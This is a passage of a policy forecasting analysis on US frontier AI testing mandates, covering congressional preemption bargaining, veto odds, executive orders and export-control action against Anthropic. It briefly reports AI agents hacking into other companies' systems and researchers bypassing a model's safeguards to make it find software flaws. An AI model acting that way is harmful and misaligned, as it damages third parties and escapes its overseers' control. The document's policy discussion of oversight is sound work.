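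Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but again lacked the votes. Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked for a proposal that Congress could enact, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

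In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burdened AI and said that states should not regulate how companies develop it. It included protections for children, but it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and did not ask for mandatory safety tests.

Members of Congress then started to offer more in exchange.

| Attempt | State laws displaced | Federal duties offered | Result |
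|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | No agreed version | None agreed | Leaders left it out |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other "undue" burdens | Child protection, no model testing | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Published safety plans | Sponsors moved its safety rules to a new bill |
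| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on reporting, audits and transparency | Safety plans, audits and an emergency power to halt models | Still in committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and a power to block models | Not enacted |
| Democratic and bipartisan bills, November–December 2026 | None that are stronger | Testing, licensing or verification | Will expire in January 2027 |

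By September, negotiators in both parties were discussing duties that nobody had offered in 2025. Then Democrats won the election, and the main frontier bills that followed left stronger state laws in place. This seems partly due to the Democrats' stronger bargaining position. A party about to control both chambers has little reason to start by offering to override state laws, but it may still agree to that later to get 60 Senate votes and the president's signature.

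#### Why the exchange has failed

A federal bill can preempt state laws the day it is enacted, while its testing requirement may have to wait for an agency to write standards. Suppose Congress displaced New York's safety law in July 2027 and gave the Commerce Department two years to write federal testing rules. Developers might have fewer duties than before until July 2029, and weak rules would make that reduction permanent.

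Democrats also distrust the officials who would enforce the federal duties. The Commerce Secretary works for a president who has called AI danger a hoax, and state attorneys general could lose the power to act. Many state officials in both parties dislike preemption on principle. The SAFE AI Act keeps stronger state laws and still has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, so a bill without preemption could still win some Republican votes.

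The two sides also disagree about which state laws a federal law should displace. Displacing only rules on the development of frontier models would affect a small number of state laws, while displacing all "AI laws" could also remove rules on chatbots for children, automated hiring and political deepfakes, which have much wider support. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, even though it was narrower than the 2025 ban.

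#### What could make it work

Congress could solve the timing problem by making preemption conditional. State testing laws would stay in force until the federal testing rules took effect, and would return if a later administration cancelled those rules. Companies would then have a reason to help the agency finish the rules. Congress could also limit preemption to state laws on the same subject as the federal duty, so that a federal testing rule would replace state testing rules but leave state liability law in place.

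Letting states enforce the federal rule might ease the distrust, because Democrats would no longer depend entirely on Trump's Commerce Department. But companies might have to defend cases in several states at once. Congress's 1998 law on children's online privacy already lets state attorneys general sue companies that break it.

As state laws take effect, companies will also have more reason to accept federal testing in exchange for getting rid of those laws. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws begin on 1 January 2027. A California law on independent verification of frontier models sets a date of 1 January 2028, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Companies would have less reason to accept federal testing if courts struck these laws down.

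*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules. A law with narrow preemption would fit that prediction, and it seems the most likely compromise to pass. Broad preemption would probably lose too many Democrats, while a bill without preemption would have to rely on Republicans like Hawley and Maloy.

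### Would Trump veto it?

Trump has spoken against regulation often enough to make a veto a serious possibility. In September 2026 he called concern about AI danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

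In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute post, Londono (2026) argues that any AI bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for moderate rules, because Democrats who want a law will have to drop their more demanding proposals. The argument is persuasive about licensing, because Trump would almost certainly veto the MONITOR Act in its present form and Congress would be unlikely to override him.

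That argument is less persuasive for testing in general, because a testing duty can be fairly light. Congress could require a few large companies to submit new models to CAISI for 30 days, then let them release the models whatever the tests found. The largest developers already submit models voluntarily, and OpenAI has asked for roughly this arrangement. Such a law would count as a mandate under the model question, but Trump could reasonably call it light.

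Preemption would give the president a stronger reason to sign. He has wanted a single federal standard since at least 2025, and he still does not have one after two failed attempts in Congress and an executive order. With Democrats in control of both chambers, he can get it only in a bill they accept. A law would also outlast his presidency, which an order might not.

His words can support either forecast. In the same September post he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This could mean that he sees no need for a law, but it also suggests that he doesn't mind the federal government having power over AI companies while he runs it. A bill that put testing in the Commerce Department, under his own appointee, would trouble him less than one that created an independent regulator. Hawley has presented his testing bill as a way to put "more process"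 around what the administration already does informally.

Trump's past vetoes are only a rough guide. He vetoed ten bills and resolutions in his first term, and Congress overrode one of those vetoes, on the defence bill for 2021. The number was low partly because a Republican Senate kept most Democratic bills from reaching him. From 2027 Democrats will control what both chambers vote on. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that he expects them to pass some popular proposals knowing that Trump will veto them. With the 60-vote rule in place, those bills will still need the votes of four Republican senators.

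An override is possible but difficult. Democrats would need about 17% of House Republicans and 25% of Senate Republicans, and members who vote for a bill often won't defy their own president to save it. Both chambers passed a bill on a Colorado water pipeline without a recorded vote, but after Trump vetoed it, the House voted 248 to 177 to override in January 2026, well short of two-thirds. About 35 Republicans voted to override. That many would be enough in the new House if every Democrat joined them, which would leave the Senate as the obstacle.

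Wallach thinks veto overrides are no longer inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the president to Congress. A testing law doesn't fit that description well, because it would mostly give power to an executive agency. A serious AI incident shortly before the vote would probably do more to produce an override than any wish in Congress to take back power.

If both chambers pass a binding frontier safety bill that displaces some state laws, it has perhaps an 85% chance of becoming law. If the bill displaces none, the chance is closer to 50%. The second figure is that high despite Trump's statements because any such bill would already have won the votes of at least four Republican senators, and Congress may have attached it to the defence bill.

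### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Current federal funding expires |
| 3 January 2027 | The 120th Congress begins |
| Mid-April 2027 | End of Democrats' first 100 days |
| December 2027 | Usual time for the fiscal 2028 defence bill |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections |
| December 2028 | Usual time for the fiscal 2029 defence bill |
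| 3 January 2029 | The 120th Congress ends |
| 20 January 2029 | Trump's term ends |

#### December 2026

The current Congress has about four weeks left, and the chance that it will pass a testing mandate seems to be about 1%. EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Congress With Oversight Power and a 60-Vote Hurdle* (2026) noted that federal funding runs out on 11 December, so members have to deal with that first. In September, Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the session after them. Democrats have little reason to hurry because they will have more votes in January.

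#### 2027

The new majority will have the most freedom in its first year. Political Wire's *Democrats Court Senate Republicans for Deals* (2026) quotes a Politico report that leaders want to use the first 100 days for bills that could appeal to Republicans. Health care, food assistance and tariffs will compete with AI for time. Even so, hearings and a first committee vote on an AI bill by summer would be realistic. If neither has happened by September, a forecaster should lower the estimate.

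The best opportunity is the defence bill for fiscal 2028. The Armed Services committees usually write their versions in late spring or summer, and a small group of leaders settles the final text near the end of the year. Supporters of a mandate could offer it as an amendment in either chamber or ask the leaders to add it to the final text.

Provisions added to the defence bill from outside the Armed Services committees normally need approval from the committees that handle the subject. Cantwell, Cruz and their House counterparts could therefore each make it difficult to add an AI testing law. This is one reason that preemption failed in the 2025 defence bill. If all of them had already accepted a testing bill, adding it to the defence bill could help it pass, because it would need no separate floor time. A testing mandate limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons would be easier to present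 as a defence measure than one covering every catastrophic risk.

#### 2028

After the first few months of 2028, the presidential campaign will make a compromise harder. Several senators may be running for president, and House members and a third of the Senate will be campaigning too. Stevenson noted that possible Democratic candidates may feel pressure to appeal to primary voters, who could want stricter rules than Republicans would accept. Congress can still act in an election year, as it did with the TikTok law in April 2024, but most of the time between July and the election will go to recess, spending bills and campaigning.

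Congress could get more done in the weeks after the election, depending on who wins. If a Democrat wins the presidency and the party keeps Congress, its leaders could wait until 20 January 2029 and write a stronger law without facing Trump's veto. Republicans would then have good reason to make a deal in December, while they could still get preemption in return. If a Republican wins, Democrats would have more reason to accept whatever deal they could get. The fiscal 2029 defence bill would probably be the last major chance for a deal.

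If a bill reaches Trump after about 21 December 2028, he can kill it by doing nothing, because Congress will have ended before his ten days run out. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. In 2020 Trump waited 12 days before vetoing the defence bill, which left Congress just enough time to override him. To leave time for an override in 2028, Congress would need to finish the bill by about mid-December.

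Trump could also sign a bill after 3 January if Congress had passed it just before its term ended, so the 20 January deadline in the model question adds a few useful days. The next Congress would have only 17 days to pass a new bill before he left office, which is very little time for anything controversial.

### The chance of a frontier AI law

There is perhaps a 45% chance that both chambers pass a binding safety bill for frontier developers in time for Trump to act on it before he leaves office. This is much higher than the usual rate for a prominent issue in a deadlocked Congress. Democratic leaders have promised to make AI a priority, Republicans have helped write several of the proposals, and the defence bill offers two good opportunities. The estimate is below half because every earlier attempt has failed over preemption. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs programme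 at George Washington University, also told Stevenson that he sees little room for bipartisan lawmaking now.

If 60% of the bills that pass would displace some state laws, the calculation is as follows.

| Type of bill | Chance both chambers pass it | Chance it then becomes law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces some state laws | 27% | 85% | 23% |
| Leaves state laws alone | 18% | 50% | 9% |
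| Either | 45% | 71% | 32% |

The 32% is the chance of any binding frontier safety law, including one that requires only safety plans or audits. Around 14 percentage points of that are for a law passing before the end of 2027, and most of the rest are for one passing in the weeks after the 2028 election. If 2027 ends without a law, the chance of one passing in the remaining time should fall to about 21%, unless a bill has already passed one chamber with substantial Republican support.

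## What presidents have ordered on model testing since 2023

The 32% estimate covers only laws that Congress might pass. A president can act without Congress, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both signed orders on frontier models. Biden required the largest developers to report the results of any safety tests they ran. Trump invited developers to show the government their models before release. Neither president ordered developers in general to test their models.

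| Date | Measure | What it asked of developers | Could a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Test models before release | Yes |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Report training plans, security measures and any red-team results | No, until the repeal in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | AI Safety Institute agreements | Give access to major models before and after release | Yes |
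| May 2026 | Further CAISI agreements | Submit models for national security testing | Yes |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Give up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Yes |
| September 2026 | Industry accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Yes |

### Biden's reporting duty

Biden began with company promises that the White House could not enforce. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to making sure their products were safe before releasing them to the public, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). They agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts test models before release.

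In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

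Companies had to report their plans, their security measures, and how their models performed in red-team tests that followed NIST guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, they had to report any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including helping amateurs obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. The order gave the government no power to delay a release.

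Few companies had much to report at first. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty mostly applied to models that companies were still planning or training.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump cancelled Order 14110. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that conflicted with his policy. While it lasted, the order arguably met the broad definition of a mandate, because companies had to send the reports, but it would not have produced a Yes on the model question.

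### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The Congressional Research Service notes two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier developers.

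The agreements did not depend on Order 14110, so they stayed in effect after its repeal. The renamed institute kept testing models under Trump and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta is the most obvious company without one.

This history could support a higher or a lower forecast. The agreements show that the government can test unreleased models without stopping companies from launching them, which makes a mandate look less disruptive. But they also give officials most of what they would want from a mandate, so creating one is less urgent. That could change quickly if a major developer refused to submit a model.

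### The draft Trump refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to selected organizations. The administration then prepared an executive order on models with advanced cyber capabilities, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, as quoted by the blogger binarybreakaway in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

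The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its developer shared it more widely. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

The 90-day review in the draft would probably have been voluntary, though accounts differ. BGR compared the draft with the signed order and described the review as voluntary in both. The two notable differences it identified in the section on frontier models were the shorter review period and a new role for the Commerce Secretary. Dropping a mandatory review would have been a much bigger change than either, so BGR would probably have mentioned it.

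Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, also wrote that the "same general fears" of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained. This suggests the earlier version was voluntary too. Companies might still have felt unable to refuse a 90-day review, which could explain why some people described it as mandatory.

There is perhaps an 85% chance that the review in the draft was voluntary, though BGR is only one source and lobbyists have their own interests. If the review was compulsory, officials close to Trump were ready to impose a mandate and he stopped them. If it was voluntary, he hesitated even over a review that companies could have declined, which suggests he is less likely to order testing than if the draft had been compulsory.

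### What Order 14409 provides

The signed order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes three things a developer would be able to do under it:

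- ask the government whether a model in development passes the threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Suppose a developer plans to share a covered model with a group of electricity companies on 1 March 2027 and release it to the public in April. If the developer gives government evaluators the full 30 days of early access, their access begins on 30 January. If they discovered on 20 February that the model can break into a common type of control system, they could warn the developer and help the electricity companies prepare, but the order gives them no power to postpone either release.

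The order also covers a narrower set of dangers than most bills in Congress. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI might still test it under a separate agreement.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

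The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

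#### The clause on mandatory licensing

Section 3(c) of the order is the clearest written evidence of the administration's position. It provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

The clause limits only how officials may interpret section 3, so the government could still create a mandate some other way. Trump could sign a different order at any time. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under federal law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two models.

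The clause also does not mention testing. A rule that required developers to test a model but let them release it whatever the result might not count as licensing, preclearance or permitting. However, officials could hardly base such a rule on this section, because its framework is explicitly voluntary. They would need another legal basis, and probably a new decision by the president.

### The unpublished framework

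The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it.

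The next day, officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was still no plan to make the details public. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

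Keeping some of this secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on a published benchmark without making them safer, and attackers might learn from it which abilities the government fears most. Those reasons apply less to the procedure, such as how a company enters a model or what happens when evaluators find a problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold. The public can normally comment on a regulation, but it had no opportunity to comment on these criteria.

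The framework almost certainly contains no hidden mandate. The order authorized only a voluntary arrangement, and federal law generally stops agencies from enforcing an unpublished rule against a company that had no notice of it. Companies may have accepted firm obligations when they joined, but those would not bind a developer that never joined. And nobody could settle a forecasting question using a document that only officials and a few companies had read.

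### The September order and accord

The order of 29 September, described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed the government's term for AI. The safety commitments came in a separate document, the White House accord with six AI companies. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" has four parts:

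- controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend
- oversight staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems
- independent audits
- a board-level committee to review the company's progress

The accord seems weaker on testing than the promises Biden obtained in 2023, which specifically included tests before release. It concentrates on monitoring and auditing instead. The administration announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

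Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the agreement left room for federal legislation. But Duball found that Trump still opposed such legislation.

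Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

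The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Its conclusions may be cautious about regulation, since Deccan Chronicle headlined its story *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not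 be tolerated". The warning does not itself create a legal duty.

On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

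If the 120 days began with the October meeting, the task force's report is due on 12 February 2027. A recommendation for mandatory testing would be a good reason to raise a forecast substantially, but a recommendation for another voluntary scheme should change it very little, because that is already the most likely result.

### What the record implies

Supporters of a mandate may be encouraged that the administration can change its policy quickly. Trump repealed the main federal duty on frontier developers on his first day back in office. Less than 17 months later, and about two months after the Mythos announcement, he gave an intelligence agency a central role in assessing commercial models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the June order as a major change in policy. The government now also has a classified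 benchmark and agreements with most of the leading developers, so it could expand its testing faster than in 2025.

The other reading is that Trump became more interested in testing without becoming more willing to require it. He rejected the May draft, signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, and accepted a nonbinding agreement in September. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which should have made a mandate easier to defend. The Congressional Research Service also thought the June order broadly continued the federal government's largely voluntary approach.

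The second reading deserves more weight because the forecast is about whether testing will be required, and the administration has considered testing several times in 2026 without making it mandatory. These decisions are not independent, since the same president made them under pressure from many of the same companies. They are still better evidence about the chance of a mandate than the growth of voluntary testing is.

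The June action against Anthropic shows that Trump's administration will use legal force when a particular model worries it. In another emergency, it might again act against one company without imposing a duty on all of them, which would not count as a yes to the model question.

There is perhaps a 10% chance that Trump decides to impose a general testing requirement by executive order or regulation before he leaves office. He would most likely do so after a serious incident that several companies' models could plausibly repeat, or after a leading developer refused to cooperate. This estimate does not account for whether existing law would let him.

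### When voluntary testing feels compulsory

The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that the distinction between voluntary and mandatory testing will matter less over time, because a voluntary framework tends to become a "de facto" standard once enough companies join. A developer that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. The firm compares this with California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which formally applies only to those vendors but could influence what other customers expect.

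Lawsuits could add to the pressure on developers to submit their models for government review. In a negligence case, a court often considers what other careful companies in the industry do. Suppose five large developers submit their models and a sixth does not. If criminals then use the sixth company's model to shut down a hospital, the patients' lawyers will ask why it skipped a review that its competitors accepted. The company might anticipate this and decide that refusing is too risky.

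The company would still be free to refuse the review, though, since the government could not fine it or block its model merely for declining. That rules out a Yes on either the Metaculus question or the model question, and section 3(c) would make it even harder to argue that Order 14409 qualifies. Informal pressure also has no clear starting date, since companies do not all stop feeling free to refuse on a particular day.

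A forecaster can therefore accept the lawyers' argument and still give a mandate a low probability. Their argument is more useful for judging the chance of legislation. If nearly every large developer already submits its models for testing, a law requiring them to do so would change little for them and would bind any competitor that had not taken part. Some companies might then prefer the law to the voluntary scheme.

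### What a new president could do

Trump's successor will take office too late to affect whether the United States requires testing before 2029, but could make a large difference if the deadline were the end of 2029.

The next president could cancel Order 14409 on the first day in office, or keep the NSA benchmark and the review system but drop the clause on licensing. A new order could also restore Biden's reporting duty and add a minimum set of tests, if a statute gave the president enough power. The government would be better prepared than in 2023, because CAISI and the NSA have already developed some of the testing methods.

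A regulation would take longer. Commerce proposed its reporting rule a little over ten months after Biden's order. At the same pace, an order signed on 20 January 2029 would lead to a proposed rule in early December and no final rule until 2030. To meet a deadline at the end of 2029, the president would probably have to put the testing requirement in the order itself, or an agency would have to use an emergency procedure.

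The chance that a president will require testing without Congress depends partly on who wins the 2028 election. Several leading Democrats in Congress already support mandatory testing, while Vance, a possible Republican candidate, has praised the voluntary approach. As a rough guess, a Democratic president might have a 25% chance of imposing a testing duty without Congress by the end of 2029, and a Republican president a 5% chance. If each party is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 15%. These estimates apply only if no mandate already exists when the new president takes office.

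## Requiring testing under existing law

If Trump decided to require testing without Congress, his lawyers would have to rely on a statute written for another purpose. The most likely candidates cover defence production, exports, foreign emergencies, government purchasing and consumer protection. None mentions testing AI models. By contrast, Congress gave an agency clear power to demand evidence before a medical device is sold.

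### Medical devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans and other images. A company usually has to send the agency evidence before it can sell such a device, and selling one without the required authorisation is illegal. Most applicants only have to show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which may not require a new trial on patients. The FDA asks for more evidence when a device is unlike anything on the market.

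In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The maker tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. The software flagged 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90% of the others.

The FDA could judge those figures because the software performed one task, whereas a general-purpose model performs many. The FDA's power also depends on what a maker sells its product for, so the agency cannot demand tests of a new chatbot merely because people ask it about their symptoms. The device rules offer a precedent for handling updates. Since December 2022, a company has been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then revise its software within that plan. Frontier developers revise their models often, so a testing rule for them would need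 something similar.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power over private industry for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), this includes the power to obtain information from businesses, which Biden used to impose his reporting duty.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to turn that duty into a permanent regulation. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), for 30 days of public comment. The proposal covered model developers and owners of very large computing clusters. According to Steptoe, companies would have had to send quarterly reports and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The rule was still unfinished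 when Trump cancelled the order behind it, and no such duty is in force today. But the statute did not change, so a later administration could propose the same rule again.

Even if the rule had been finished, it would have required companies to submit reports but not to run tests. The government can ask for the results of tests a company has already run, but it is much less clear that it can make the company run new ones and report the results. A judge might let the government require an automated test that takes an afternoon but not a six-month trial with 200 participants.

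The act also lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. In theory, Commerce could order early access to a new model for CAISI and insist on delivery before the developer served anyone else. But under current law the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Access to a model doesn't fit that description well, because CAISI's testing would leave about as much access for everyone else.

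In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week and blacklisted the company instead, so no court had to decide whether the act could be used this way.

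Most of the act, including the power to obtain information, is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap bill drafted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extended the act past 30 September. Other programmes in the same part of the bill run to 11 December 2026, so the act probably does too, which would make it due for another renewal within days. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, so a long lapse is unlikely. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but limit priority contracts to declared emergencies and disasters. Members often attach other changes to these renewals, and a sentence or two could give the president the power to require AI testing or deny that power.

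### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

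#### The Anthropic suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

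Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

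The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of what this meant. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company later reported that every model it tried, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result.

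On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which CAISI tested. Anthropic said the filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). S&P Global (2026) called the change a partial reversal, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

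#### The legal basis

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. That regulation was an odd basis for the order, which also applied to Canadians.

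The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Toronto who types a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

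Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputed this, noting that the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner finished software as handing over its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from one to the other. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a restricted item.

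No court has settled the argument. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### Whether the government can already stop a release

In practice, the government can require testing under existing law, at least for a few weeks. The June order recalled Fable after it had been public for three days, but Commerce could send the same letter the day before a launch. It may not need to send one, since another developer said on the day of the second letter that it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

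Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. That is close to a threat and probably makes developers less willing to refuse a test.

A letter to one company is still not a testing mandate. The June letter stopped all use of the models only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents, so such letters may have less force as companies learn to verify nationality.

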